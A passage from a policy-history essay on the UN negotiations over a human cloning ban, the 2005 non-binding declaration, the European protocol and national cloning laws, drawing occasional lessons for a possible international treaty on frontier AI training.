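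These countries had a stake in research cloning even without laboratories, and some of their delegates expected their people to bear its burdens and see few of its benefits. In 2003, the research required a lot of human eggs. Tanzania's delegate said that most developing countries could not afford to take part in the science and would only supply the eggs, which poor women would provide under exploitative conditions, with no care afterwards. Nigeria feared that developing countries would become "easy prey" for a trade in embryos. Several African delegates also wanted the money spent on HIV/AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis instead.

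But not all of these concerns required a comprehensive treaty. A government worried about the export of eggs could forbid it at home, and a treaty could have prohibited the trade while letting each state decide whether to allow research cloning. A total ban on cloning would have addressed the concern only if the countries likely to buy the eggs had joined.

The United States did not fit the pattern. It had a large biotechnology industry, yet it campaigned for a treaty that The Washington Times described as tougher than American law. A moral objection to destroying embryos explains its conduct well enough, since President Bush's administration also wanted a total ban at home, which Congress had not passed. The campaign led some to suspect that the United States wanted to limit what its rivals could earn from cloning research while its own government restricted public money for embryonic stem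 cell research. The committee's debates contain no evidence for this, and a treaty that the United States ratified would have bound American companies too.

In the debates, the United States accused other states of self-interest. Willson said that the world should not stand still because "a few States wanted to reap profit from the biotechnology industry". Britain's delegate described the same research as a possible source of treatment for millions of people with incurable diseases, though the same laboratory could pursue both profit and treatments.

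### Britain's refusal

Britain's delegate said in October that the country could never be a party to a convention that aimed at a global ban on research cloning. In December its ambassador, Emyr Jones Parry, went further in the United Nations' *72nd plenary meeting* (2003). He said that Britain would not help to draft such a convention or apply it in national law, and that the research would continue in Britain.

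Britain's position came out of more than 20 years of debate about embryo research, in Parliament and among the public. In a free vote in 2001, members of Parliament had decided by three to one to allow research cloning and forbid reproductive cloning. A regulator licensed each project, and no one could experiment on an embryo more than 14 days old. Britain was not going to abandon this policy because of a UN resolution passed by a narrow majority. Jones Parry said that Britain had no wish to impose its view on others, and blamed Costa Rica's supporters for having "effectively destroyed the possibility" of the ban that everyone wanted.

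That was a little one-sided, because Britain and its allies had also voted for the delay. But the refusal raised a serious problem for the comprehensive camp. Sweden's delegate had already said that negotiating on a mandate without consensus would exclude the states that knew how to clone. Willson answered that the few states unwilling to ratify should not hold back the many that were willing.

The treaty's many supporters would have gained little from it. Britain would have stayed out and continued to license research, and China, which held that any treaty required consensus, would probably have stayed out too. The many countries that joined would have been ones where hardly anyone was cloning embryos.

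Such a treaty would still have had some uses. Monaco's delegate pointed out that it would protect countries with no cloning law, where a scientist might otherwise move after a ban elsewhere. It would have made research cloning less respectable, and it might have discouraged governments that had not yet decided whether to allow it. Ratification by the United States would have removed one of the most capable countries from the field. At most, these effects would have slowed the spread of the practice, but the sponsors had promised to end it.

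The narrow treaty had a similar but smaller weakness, since the United States might have refused to join it. The United States objected to what the narrow treaty left out and had no wish to protect cloned births, whereas Britain objected to the comprehensive treaty because it wanted to continue doing what that treaty would forbid. A state that rejects a treaty for being too narrow can still ban the practice at home, so its absence does less damage.

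An AI treaty would face the same test, and the number of countries that signed it would be a poor measure of success. Companies in the United States and China train most of the strongest models. If a hundred other governments agreed to prohibit frontier training and these two stayed out, the work would continue, because most parties would be banning something they were not doing. A few countries without frontier developers do have an advantage that Tanzania and Nigeria lacked, because they make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. They could make a halt harder to evade by controlling what they sell. That would help enforce an agreement that the United States and China had accepted, but it is unlikely to replace one.

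## 2005: a non-binding declaration and the dispute over human dignity

### Why both sides gave up the treaty

In October 2004 Costa Rica and Belgium returned to the Sixth Committee with revised drafts. According to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Text Calls for Further Discussions on Human Cloning*, Belgium's new text would have allowed no reservations to the ban on reproductive cloning and would have required states to prevent the results of research cloning from helping anyone trying to produce a child. These provisions partly addressed the worry about rogue clinics, but not the objections of governments that opposed the research itself.

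Costa Rica still had more than 60 co-sponsors and Belgium more than 20. But Angola, Chile and Malawi withdrew from Costa Rica's list and Spain was no longer on it, according to *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning* (2006) by Mahnoush Arsanjani, a lawyer in the UN's Office of Legal Affairs. Arsanjani writes that delay appealed to some delegations because stem cell research had become an election issue in the United States, which made it harder for the Bush administration to soften its position, and a new president might change that position.

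The committee put off its decision until after the American election of 2 November, which Bush won. With no compromise in sight, it scheduled a vote for 19 November. Neither side had much to gain from a vote. Supporters of a comprehensive ban might have won a mandate, but Britain and others had already refused to work under it. The proposal for a narrow ban had fewer sponsors and faced American opposition. Marc Pecsteen, the Belgian negotiator, said the division was so deep that "any treaty would not make it" (Times Higher Education, *UN treaty on human cloning proves unattainable*, 2004).

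Italy then proposed a declaration to replace both drafts. According to the Progress Educational Trust's *UN sidesteps international cloning ban*, the United States abandoned its campaign for a treaty banning all cloning, although Bush had personally asked the General Assembly for a total ban. Both sides had less to lose from a declaration than from a treaty. Britain and Belgium could go on licensing research, and Costa Rica and the United States could hope for a UN condemnation of all cloning that no country would have to ratify. The committee's chairman, Mohamed Bennouna of Morocco, told The Washington Times (2004) that a split over cloning would have been "unbearable" for the international community. The committee cancelled the vote on 19 November and agreed to finish the declaration in February.

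### From "human being" to "human life"

Italy's draft called on states to prohibit "any attempts to create human life through cloning processes" and any research with that aim. Costa Rica's ambassador, Bruno Stagno Ugarte, later said that Costa Rica and Belgium had negotiated the text and that Italy had joined when they got stuck (United Nations, *Summary record of the 28th meeting*, 2005). He said the result was essentially Belgium's language, except for "a small but clever change" by Italy, which had replaced "being" with "life".

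The scope of the text depended on that one word. A cloned embryo is alive and its cells are human, so "human life" easily describes it, but the states had been divided since 2002 over whether it is a human being. Under Belgium's wording, Britain could have supported a ban on creating a human being by cloning and still allowed research on five-day-old embryos. Italy's wording would have made that position hard to defend.

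A working group met on 14, 15 and 18 February 2005 to settle the text. Belgium offered it three alternatives, which the United Nations' *Report of the Working Group established pursuant to General Assembly decision 59/547* (2005) reproduces:

- restore "a human being";
- prohibit all cloning "contrary to human dignity", without defining it;
- record that research cloning raised ethical questions on which no international agreement existed, and ask each state to legislate on them.

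The third described the state of opinion most accurately. But it would also have recorded the comprehensive side's moral claim as one view among several, so it was unlikely to be adopted.

Bennouna wrote his own compromise, then withdrew it on the last day because it lacked consensus. Honduras then submitted the text as a Honduran proposal. The text dropped the earlier reference to creating human life. It asked states to protect human life in the life sciences, to prohibit cloning in terms that each side could interpret in its own way, to prevent the exploitation of women, and to take HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria into account when financing medical research. Several African delegations had been raising those diseases since 2003, and the funding clause came from a Belgian amendment.

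### The votes

According to UN records, the Sixth Committee met at 4.25 p.m. on 18 February and finished by 6.45. Honduras asked the committee to consider its text first. Belgium objected that most delegations had seen the text only that morning, then proposed three amendments. The General Assembly voted on the resulting declaration on 8 March.

| Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Outcome |
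|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consider the Honduran text before Italy's | 69 | 39 | 39 | Adopted |
| Belgium: quote UNESCO's 1997 article against reproductive cloning in the preamble | 59 | 47 | 41 | Adopted |
| Belgium: delete the paragraph on protecting human life | 48 | 57 | 42 | Rejected |
| Belgium: prohibit reproductive cloning by name in the main clause | 52 | 55 | 42 | Rejected |
| The amended declaration, in committee | 71 | 35 | 43 | Adopted |
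| The declaration, in the General Assembly | 84 | 34 | 37 | Adopted |

The third Belgian amendment was the last real chance for a clear statement. It would have called on states to prohibit reproductive cloning outright, and other forms of cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". Chile, Ecuador, Germany and Mexico had supported Belgium's first amendment but abstained on this one. If all four had voted for it, it would have passed by 56 to 55. Because it was defeated, the declaration explicitly mentions reproductive cloning, the subject of the whole negotiation, only once, in a preamble that does not call on states to act.

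The increase from 71 votes to 84 came mostly from states that had missed the committee meeting. Five of these, Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, the Dominican Republic, Palau and the Solomon Islands, had just reduced their debts to the UN below the level at which a member loses its vote, as the United Nations (2005) announced at the same session. Thirty-six states missed the later vote, and the 84 supporters made up 44% of the UN's 191 members.

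The two sides described this result differently. Costa Rica's ambassador claimed "the majority support of the international community", according to C-Fam's *UN General Assembly Calls on Nations to Ban All Forms of Human Cloning*. After the committee vote, Germany's delegate had complained that the text lacked the support of even half the membership, as the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) reports. The majority was legally comfortable, because the Assembly counts only votes for and against, and 71% of those were in favour. But a declaration has only political force, so the abstaining and absent states matter more than in an ordinary resolution. Seven absentees, including Russia and Nigeria, later told the UN that they had meant to vote yes. Their votes would have raised support to only 91 states, or 48% of the membership.

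### What "inasmuch as" allowed each side to say

In the main clause, the Assembly called for a ban on all forms of cloning people "inasmuch as they are incompatible with" human dignity and with protecting human life. In English, "inasmuch as" usually means "because". On that reading, the Assembly declared all cloning incompatible with dignity and asked states to ban it for that reason. But the phrase can also mean "to the extent that". On that reading, the Assembly asked states to ban only the forms that offend dignity or endanger life, and each government can judge which ones do. The French and Spanish versions, which Arsanjani quotes, use "dans la mesure où" and "en la medida en que", which are closer to the second meaning. China's delegate complained that the Chinese version mistranslated the phrase.

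The second reading doesn't settle the matter either, because it requires a government to ban research cloning only if that government considers a cloned embryo a human life.

Supporters of a total ban read the declaration as prohibiting all human cloning. The Washington Times (2005) reported President Bush's statement that the world had "spoken clearly" against human cloning, and even the UN's news service used the headline *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* (2005). That headline overstated the legal effect of a non-binding declaration. South Africa's delegate, who abstained, called the language "deliberately ambiguous" and argued that research cloning was consistent with the text because its purpose was to protect human life. Russia supported the declaration on the understanding that states would forbid reproductive cloning but could allow research cloning.

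Belgium had used "inasmuch as" in its own amendment, so the phrase was not a trick by the comprehensive side. The narrow side could not accept the combination of "all forms", a reference to "human life" and no separate ban on cloned births. Britain's delegate acknowledged that some states thought the text ambiguous enough to vote for, but said his government could not do so in good faith when others might read it as a total ban.

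The ambiguity protected very little in practice. Britain, Belgium, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands said they would not change their policies. But Nigeria and Libya called the declaration a step towards a comprehensive convention, and Nigeria wanted the UN to write one within five years, which the UN never did.

### The Holy See's argument from dignity

The Vatican set out the fullest case for a total ban in a paper that it circulated to every delegation. The Holy See (2004) rested its moral case on a distinction between two meanings of dignity. "Attributed dignity" is the worth that other people assign to someone on the basis of abilities or powers, so it can be unequal and arbitrary. The dignity that grounds human rights is intrinsic and belongs equally to all human beings, whatever their physical or intellectual condition. From there the argument runs as follows:

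1. Every human being has intrinsic dignity, and nobody may treat a human being merely as a means to someone else's ends.
2. Nuclear transfer produces a new organism with its own identity, and that organism is already a human being.
3. Research cloning creates this human being in order to use it as laboratory material and destroy it.
4. Research cloning is therefore a grave offence against dignity, however good its medical purpose.

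The Holy See concluded that research cloning was ethically worse than reproductive cloning, because reproductive cloning at least gives the embryo a chance to be born. A treaty banning only reproductive cloning therefore had little appeal for the Vatican and its allies. If the embryo is a human being, such a treaty lets scientists create it but forbids implanting it, which is the only step that could keep it alive.

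Archbishop Celestino Migliore, the Holy See's observer at the UN, told the committee that the paper rested on "the logic of right reason and not on religious beliefs" (Migliore, 2004). That is a fair description of its form, since it cites no scripture or church teaching and much of it consists of references to biology journals. The paper argued that stem cells from bone marrow and umbilical cord blood were already helping patients, while embryonic stem cells had caused tumours in animals and cured nobody. In an earlier speech, Migliore (2003) had raised the same worry as Tanzania about poor women supplying the eggs.

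The second step is the weak point. Biology can show that a five-day-old embryo is living and human and will develop under the right conditions, but not that it already has the moral standing of a child or an adult. A person can accept everything the Holy See said about intrinsic dignity and still deny that a blastocyst has it, perhaps because a blastocyst has no nervous system and cannot feel or want anything. The Holy See would reply that this brings back attributed dignity by making worth depend on abilities. That is a serious reply, and nonreligious philosophers have made similar ones. But the two sides would still disagree about who counts as a human being, and a treaty committee had no means of settling that.

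The medical arguments were easier to test than those about human dignity, but they mattered less to the result. Even if research cloning had cured diabetes the following year, the Holy See would still have opposed it, because Migliore's case against using one human life as an instrument for another did not depend on whether the research worked.

### Islamic law and the search for consensus

Like the Vatican, most Muslim jurists opposed cloning to produce children, but for different reasons. In 1997 the Islamic Fiqh Academy in Jeddah, the OIC's council of jurists, ruled against human cloning by any method that multiplies people, while allowing the cloning of plants and animals within limits. Cloning produces a child without a father's sperm, which disrupts Islamic family law's rules on lineage, marriage and inheritance.

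The two traditions differ more on the early embryo. Many Muslim jurists hold that the soul enters the fetus 120 days after conception, and others put it at 40 days. Before then, in their view, the embryo deserves respect but lacks the full standing of a person. A blastocyst is only four or five days old, so this view leaves room for embryo research, though not automatically for research cloning. In December 2003 the Muslim World League's council of jurists in Mecca permitted taking stem cells from surplus fertility-treatment embryos but ruled out using embryos cloned for the purpose.

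An Islamic government could therefore reject both UN camps. It might oppose research cloning without accepting the Catholic view of the embryo, or wait to see whether the research produced treatments. Several OIC members said they wanted to learn more about its medical potential. Arsanjani adds that the group also had diplomatic reasons for insisting on consensus. Doing so kept OIC members out of a quarrel between powerful states with which they had close relations, and it supported their position in parallel talks on a treaty against nuclear terrorism, where some of them wanted decisions made by consensus. States adopted that treaty by consensus in April 2005, a month after the vote on cloning.

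In February, Turkey's delegate repeated for the OIC that a declaration on cloning would have value only if every member state approved it, and the group reserved the right to abstain. OIC members did not share a single position, so neither camp could win them over as a bloc. In the Assembly, 23 of them voted for the declaration, including Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Bangladesh, while 18 abstained, including Egypt, Iran, Indonesia and Pakistan. Bahrain, Djibouti, Iraq, Kuwait and Sierra Leone voted yes in the Assembly after abstaining in committee three weeks earlier.

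### Diversity against universality

The states that wanted to allow research cloning argued that countries had different beliefs about the moral value of embryos, and rarely that embryos had none. South Korea's delegate said that "human life" had different meanings in different societies and religions, so each state should interpret the term for itself. Singapore's delegate said that no state, ethnic group or religion should prevail over others whose beliefs were just as deeply held. He said the wish for a ban on cloned births "had been hijacked" by people who wanted to stop valuable research. Britain said that it respected the differences that led other countries to forbid research cloning, and wanted the same respect for its own decision to allow it.

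The Holy See disagreed, arguing that the world "cannot take two different roads" on who has human rights. If dignity belongs to everyone, a government cannot suspend it by citing national culture. The principle is sound. No delegate would have accepted cultural diversity as a defence of killing adults for their organs, and all of these governments wanted a worldwide rule against cloned births, regardless of cultural differences.

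Singapore answered the charge of inconsistency by saying it wanted common rules where states agreed and national rules where they did not. That is a workable way to negotiate, but it does not answer someone who believes that research cloning kills a human being, because a wrong does not become acceptable when governments disagree about it. People who appeal to universal dignity, however, assume that it covers the embryo, which is the point in dispute.

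Appeals to human dignity couldn't settle the dispute because both sides made them. South Korea said research cloning could enhance dignity by relieving the suffering of millions of patients, while Costa Rica said dignity must always prevail over the interests of science. When states deleted and restored phrases about dignity in February 2005, their underlying disagreement was about embryos.

### Countries that voted against their own laws

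If the vote had simply measured opinion about embryos, states would have voted in line with their laws at home. Several did not.

Canada prohibited cloning for any purpose but voted against the declaration. Its delegate objected that the text went beyond the committee's mandate into "the complex area of reproductive rights". The delegate was presumably concerned about abortion, since a promise to protect "human life" could be applied to much more than cloning research.

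**Norway** also banned both kinds of cloning and had voted with Costa Rica against the delay in 2003. Its delegate would have joined a consensus, but saw no merit in a non-binding declaration that was put to a vote and did not express a common view.

France, which also banned research cloning at home, voted no because others might read the text as forbidding the practice everywhere. Germany, its partner in starting the talks, voted yes. By 2004 Germany had already stopped sponsoring the narrow draft, which Arsanjani attributes to the country's more conservative approach to stem cell research. Christian Much said there was no cause for celebration, but hoped the text would be a first step out of the "anarchy" surrounding cloning.

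**Spain** changed sides. In 2002 it had led the states seeking a ban on all human cloning, and in 2003 it co-sponsored Costa Rica's draft. After the Socialists won the election of March 2004, the new government slightly relaxed the limits on stem cell research. Arsanjani suggests this is why Spain was no longer listed as a sponsor of Costa Rica's draft. Spain abstained in committee in February 2005 and voted against the declaration in March. Its delegate told the Assembly that Spain favoured research cloning, and asked for "human being" in place of "human life". Spain also complained that the declaration ignored the fundamental differences between reproductive and research cloning, although it had argued in 2002 that both offended dignity equally.

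Spain's reversal shows the risk of relying on a coalition of governments. Spain had supported Costa Rica's camp because of one party's policy, and it stopped when voters elected another party. The new government would have found it harder to leave a treaty ratified in 2003 than a list of sponsors.

### Did religion stall the talks?

Arsanjani concluded that the cloning talks gave a glimpse of the impasses that international lawmaking will face "when negotiations lose a secular tone". She argued that the subject had begun as a narrow question of bioethics and grew into a debate about human rights, religion and culture.

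She draws a comparison with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 1948 Brazil wanted it to state that human beings are created in the image of God. China's delegate replied that he had not tried to put his own people's traditions, which differed from those of the Christian West, into the text. The drafters chose neutral words. Eleanor Roosevelt, who chaired the drafting, said that the wording let each person supply their own reason for believing in human equality. Forty-eight states voted for the declaration and none against.

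The cloning negotiators tried much the same thing with the phrase "inasmuch as", and it failed. The religious tone of some of the debate does not explain the failure. The American delegate spoke of the "sanctity of human life" and a "culture of life", but the Holy See, the most openly religious participant, took care to argue in secular terms. The votes did not follow religion closely either. Brazil, Belgium, France and Spain, all with large Catholic populations, opposed the declaration, and Canada and Norway opposed it for reasons unrelated to faith.

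A better explanation is that vague language can cover a disagreement about reasons but not one about conduct. In 1948 delegates could agree that people had rights while disagreeing about where those rights came from. In 2005 they disagreed about whether a scientist in London or Seoul could continue research cloning, and no wording could have both allowed and stopped that work. The 1948 approach would have worked well for cloned births, which the Vatican, China and Britain opposed for different reasons. All three could have signed the same sentence against them, but one side refused to sign a text that covered only cloned births.

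Arsanjani is still partly right, because religious conviction made the refusal firmer. People who believe that a practice kills human beings cannot easily accept it in return for concessions elsewhere. But an equally strong secular conviction would have had the same effect. Governments that agreed to forbid "uncontrollable" AI would face the same problem, however secular their language, if they had not settled whether the ban covered the next large training run.

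### A cheaper deal that nobody made

Within a few years, the research that had divided the states looked much less promising. South Korean scientists under Hwang Woo-suk had reported stem cells from a cloned human embryo in 2004, and Arsanjani records that American scientists feared falling behind. In January 2006 the journal *Science* retracted Hwang's papers because he had fabricated the results. Later that year Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into cells that behaved much like embryonic stem cells, and in 2007 it did the same with human cells. These induced pluripotent stem cells could be matched to a patient without using eggs or cloned embryos. The Holy See had backed a different kind of cell, but its claim that medicine could advance without ethically objectionable research now looked stronger.

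This should have made a compromise easier for both sides. Britain and its allies would have given up less by accepting limits on research cloning. Supporters of a comprehensive ban could have expected fewer cloned embryos under a narrow treaty, so they had less to lose by banning cloned births first.

The United Nations University's Institute of Advanced Studies tried to reopen the question in 2007 by arguing for a binding ban on reproductive cloning that allowed controlled research. It warned that without a ban, governments should prepare to protect cloned people from discrimination and abuse. In 2008 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, a panel of independent experts, began to examine whether the world needed a convention. The disagreement about research cloning returned, and by 2011 the review had ended without treaty negotiations. In 2015 the committee recommended a binding international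 ban on reproductive cloning, but governments have not negotiated one.

The lower stakes did not make agreement easier. Supporters of a comprehensive ban objected to creating even one embryo for destruction, so needing fewer embryos did not remove their objection. Britain had defended its right to decide for itself as well as the hope of cures, and a disappointing experiment did not weaken that right. Scientists in Oregon finally obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, so a government that had kept the option open could feel that it had been prudent.

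Cloning also seemed less urgent by then. In 2002 France and Germany had feared that a cloned baby would be born within a year or two, but no such birth had been verified. The weaker case for research meant that governments would have to give up less for a treaty, but fewer of them now saw a reason to give up anything.

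## Bans that became law: the European protocol and national statutes

Europe already had a binding ban on cloning people when the UN talks began. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the European Union, opened the treaty for signature in Paris on 12 January 1998, less than eleven months after the announcement of Dolly. It entered into force on 1 March 2001, once five states had ratified it. Five months later France and Germany asked the UN for a treaty open to all countries.

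### A sentence with two readings

The European ban is a protocol added to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, which states signed at Oviedo, Spain, in 1997. Article 1 of the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) forbids "any intervention seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another human being", alive or dead. The protocol counts two people as genetically identical if they share the same nuclear genes, so the ban covers a clone even if its mitochondrial genes come from a separate egg donor. A state that joins may not make exceptions, but it can leave on about three months' notice.

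The drafters left the definition of "human being" to each country's law, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol to the Convention* (1998). When the Netherlands signed, it declared that it understood the term to mean only "a human being who has been born", so on the Dutch reading the protocol forbids only cloned births. Slovakia, by contrast, copied the protocol's ban into its health law and extended the offence in its criminal code to a human being "in any stage of its formation", as UNESCO's *Report of the Working Group of IBC on Human Cloning* (2008) records. A Slovak scientist who cloned an embryo to obtain stem cells could go to prison for three to eight years.

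Governments can also interpret the UN's 2005 declaration in different ways, but the European protocol sets a firm minimum. No government can deny that a child is a human being, whatever its view of embryos, so every party to the protocol has to forbid cloned births.

The open definition also mattered less than it seems, because the parent convention forbids creating embryos for research, and a state cannot ratify the protocol without ratifying the convention. Some countries that let scientists create embryos have therefore stayed out. Belgium and Britain never signed, and Sweden signed but did not ratify. Spain ratified in 2000. Its 2007 law on biomedical research forbids creating embryos solely for experiments but allows nuclear transfer to obtain stem cells, provided that this does not involve creating an embryo solely for that purpose. These two rules are compatible only if the product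 of nuclear transfer is not an embryo, a fine distinction on which Spain has had to rely.

### Why Britain and Germany never signed

By November 2025, 24 of the Council of Europe's 46 members had ratified the protocol, according to its *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025). The most recent was Türkiye in 2017. Another nine, including Denmark, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, have signed but not ratified. None of the six non-members listed, which include the United States, Japan and the Holy See, has signed.

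Britain and Germany, the two largest absentees, are usually said to have stayed out because Britain found the parent convention too strict and Germany found it too lax. The evidence supports the German half of this explanation fairly well. *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine*, a summary by the German bioethics reference centre DRZE, describes a fierce controversy in Germany, where critics objected that the convention allowed some research on people unable to consent. Most German ethicists and lawyers thought the criticism mistaken, but Germany still stayed out. German law had forbidden cloning since 1990, so cloning was not the obstacle.

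The British half is harder to confirm. In April 1999 Baroness Hayman, speaking for the government, told the House of Lords that Britain could not sign the protocol without first signing the convention. The government was still consulting on the convention's research provisions as part of a wider consultation on decisions for people without mental capacity, according to Hansard (1999), the official record of Parliament. The next month she said these provisions were "entirely unrelated to cloning" (Hansard). Five years later a health minister still gave unresolved domestic policy as the reason for not signing, according to Hansard (2004).

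According to British ministers, the provisions that held Britain up in 1999 concerned medical research on people who cannot consent, much the same subject as the German controversy. Ministers did not give the ban on creating embryos for research as the reason, although it would certainly have been a problem for Britain, which licensed the practice.

Either way, both countries supported the cloning ban but stayed outside it because of something else in the parent treaty. The Council of Europe had been able to move fast because it could attach a short protocol to an existing convention. But this meant that a government with doubts about any part of the convention could not accept the ban separately.

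A country can also ban cloning at home without being party to the protocol. President Chirac of France criticised the countries that had not signed, and Lord Alton, raising this criticism in the Lords, suggested that they might become safe havens for cloners. France itself signed on the first day but still has not ratified the protocol, yet French law treats reproductive cloning as a "crime against the human species" and punishes it with 30 years in prison.

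### Three kinds of national law

National statutes cover far more countries than the protocol does. UNESCO attached a study of these statutes to its 2008 report. The study covered 57 countries, according to the World Congress for Freedom of Scientific Research's *UNESCO Study on National Legislation concerning Human Cloning* (2009). The laws fall into three groups.

| Type of law | Examples | Maximum prison term for reproductive cloning |
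|---|---|---|
| All cloning banned | Canada, Chile, Germany, Italy, Norway | Ten years in Canada, five in Germany, three months in Norway |
| Reproductive cloning banned, research cloning not expressly forbidden | Israel, New Zealand, Ukraine | Five years in New Zealand |
| Reproductive cloning banned, research cloning allowed under a licence or official guidelines | Australia, Britain, Japan, Singapore | Fifteen years in Australia, ten in the other three |

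Some countries are hard to classify because UNESCO's notes sometimes count research on embryos left over from fertility treatment as research cloning. For example, the notes describe France as allowing research cloning under strict conditions, but the French rules they cite concern embryos from fertility clinics, and France forbade cloning embryos. The study also leaves out countries that rely on guidelines, so a missing country may still have a policy.

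Governments were fairly evenly divided on research cloning while the UN was still debating it. Of the countries that *Variations and voids* compared in 2004, 17 did not permit research cloning and up to 13 may have permitted it.

This division continued after the General Assembly's 2005 declaration called for the protection of human life, and governments kept legislating according to their own views of the embryo. Sweden's law allowing research cloning took effect on 1 April 2005, less than four weeks after the vote. Australia had banned both kinds of cloning in 2002, but in 2006 it began to license the creation of cloned embryos for research. Chile passed a total ban in 2006 and Algeria in 2008.

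No country in the study repealed a ban to allow cloned births, but Russia let one lapse. Its five-year moratorium of April 2002 expired in 2007, and parliament had not renewed it by September 2008. Israel also chose a five-year ban, but its parliament extended it in 2004. Both countries opposed cloning people, and they differed only in whether legislators acted in time. If supporters of an AI moratorium accept a time limit to win votes, they risk it lapsing in the same way.

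### The United States: the same quarrel in Congress

Representative Vernon Ehlers, a Michigan Republican, introduced the first bill against human cloning in early March 1997, days after the news about Dolly. Members of both parties later introduced other bills, but none became law, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*.

The US House of Representatives passed a comprehensive ban twice, by 265 votes to 162 on 31 July 2001 and by 241 to 155 on 27 February 2003. The first vote came a week before France and Germany wrote to the UN. In the Senate, supporters of the comprehensive ban faced a rival proposal to forbid only reproductive cloning, and neither group had the 60 votes needed to end debate. In 2004 The New Atlantis, a journal that favoured a total ban, likened the UN's deadlock to the one in Congress.

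Almost nobody in the Senate wanted cloned births, but no federal statute forbade them because, as at the UN, each side preferred no law to the other's version.

The Senate's deadlock also means that if Costa Rica's draft had become a convention, the United States would probably have stayed outside it along with Britain, even though the Bush administration had promoted the treaty at the UN and American diplomats had helped to write it. Ratification requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 vote, and supporters of a comprehensive ban could not find 60 votes to pass it as domestic law.

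Congress has restricted federal money for research cloning but has not banned human cloning, so the law varies by state. The New Atlantis' *State Laws on Human Cloning* counts seven states that clearly forbid both reproductive and research cloning, including Michigan, Virginia and Arizona, and ten that forbid reproductive cloning but permit research cloning, including California, Massachusetts and New Jersey. In the other states, a private clinic that cloned a human might not break any state cloning law.

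### Britain: a definition that missed the technique

In 1999 Hayman had also told the Lords that British law already reflected the protocol's principles. The legal basis for that claim was weaker than she thought. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 forbade replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell, but nuclear transfer, the method that produced Dolly, replaces the nucleus of an egg. The Act also defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, which nuclear transfer does not involve.

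The ProLife Alliance, which opposed research cloning, took the government to court over this gap. On 15 November 2001 the High Court agreed that the Act did not cover embryos made by nuclear transfer. The judgment left both research and reproductive cloning unregulated, so an Italian fertility doctor could in theory have set up a clinic in London.

The government rushed a bill through Parliament, and the Human Reproductive Cloning Act became law on 4 December, 19 days after the judgment. The Act made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation. It did not cover research. Parliament could pass it so quickly for two reasons, neither of which applied at the UN: the Act covered only what members agreed on, and the existing majority for research cloning left opponents no realistic chance of widening it to cover research.

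The Court of Appeal reversed the judgment in January 2002, and the House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld the reversal in 2003. The 1990 Act therefore covered cloned embryos, and laboratories needed a licence to make them. In 2008 Parliament replaced the emergency law with a general rule about which embryos a doctor may implant.

The drafters in 1990 tried to foresee cloning but described the wrong technique. In 2008, UNESCO's working group worried about a similar gap, because scientists might one day grow eggs and sperm from reprogrammed body cells, or clone someone without using an embryo in the usual sense. It recommended defining cloning by its purpose, with implantation as the test. This problem is harder for AI legislators. A law that describes how frontier models are trained today could soon miss the most capable systems, and AI development has no single, visible step like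 implantation that makes the purpose clear.

### South Korea and China: rules written after a scandal

South Korea's National Assembly passed the Bioethics and Safety Act on 29 December 2003, and it took effect at the start of 2005. The act bans implanting a cloned embryo in a uterus, maintaining it there or giving birth as a result, with a maximum sentence of ten years. Its wording covers the woman who carries the clone as well as the doctor, whereas most other countries' bans are aimed at the doctor.

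The Act allowed research cloning, the field in which Hwang Woo-suk would soon make South Korea famous. According to UNESCO, the authorities suspended stem cell research when his fraud came to light, and the National Bioethics Committee lifted the suspension in March 2007. The ban on cloned births stayed in place throughout.

China had no national statute on cloning during the UN talks. According to *Variations and voids*, ministerial regulations prohibited reproductive cloning and allowed research cloning. Chinese delegates took the same position in New York. Hong Kong, which has its own legal system, had banned the cloning of any embryo in 2000.

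A hospital that breaks ministerial rules can lose its licence, but breaking them is not in itself a crime. This became a problem in 2018, when the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Chinese law did not make this a crime, so a court in Shenzhen convicted him of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. An amendment to the criminal law, in force since March 2021, now makes it a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, with up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. The gene-editing experiment prompted this criminal ban on cloned births, which came 16 years after the UN declaration.

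### Have the national laws become international law?

The lawyer Arnold Pronto has argued that these national laws may together amount to customary international law. If so, states would have to prevent cloned births even though they never agreed on a treaty.

A rule becomes customary law when states follow it widely and consistently, and do so because they believe the law requires it. Lawyers call this belief *opinio juris*. The rule then binds every state except those that objected persistently while it was forming.

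The first ingredient of a customary rule is fairly strong for reproductive cloning. Dozens of countries across every inhabited continent forbid it, and no government defended it in four years of UN debates. UNESCO's members unanimously declared in 1997 that it "shall not be permitted", and in 1998 the World Health Organization's assembly urged its members to take legal measures against it. States openly disagree about research cloning, so a customary rule would cover only reproductive cloning, as in the narrow ban that France and Germany failed to obtain.

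Even here the practice has gaps. UNESCO's study omits most UN members, and the United States, one of the countries best able to clone a person, has no federal ban. If nobody in a country is trying to clone a person, the absence of cloning there doesn't clearly show that the country is following a rule.

The second ingredient is the weak point. Legislators may forbid cloning because it is dangerous, offends their idea of dignity or repels voters, and none of these reasons involves a duty to other states. Australia, for example, banned cloning after its Attorney-General's Department had advised a parliamentary inquiry that the 1997 UNESCO declaration was not binding, although it might reflect current international thinking (Australian Parliament's *International Regulatory Framework*).

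Governments' conduct at the UN also counts against Pronto's argument. France and Germany asked for a treaty because they thought states were not yet bound. UNESCO's working group took the same view in 2008, when it called a non-binding declaration insufficient and asked for a convention. A supporter could answer that states often write treaties to confirm rules they already accept, and that the 1997 wording sounds like a statement of law. This is possible, but Russia did not act like a state that believed itself bound when it let its moratorium expire.

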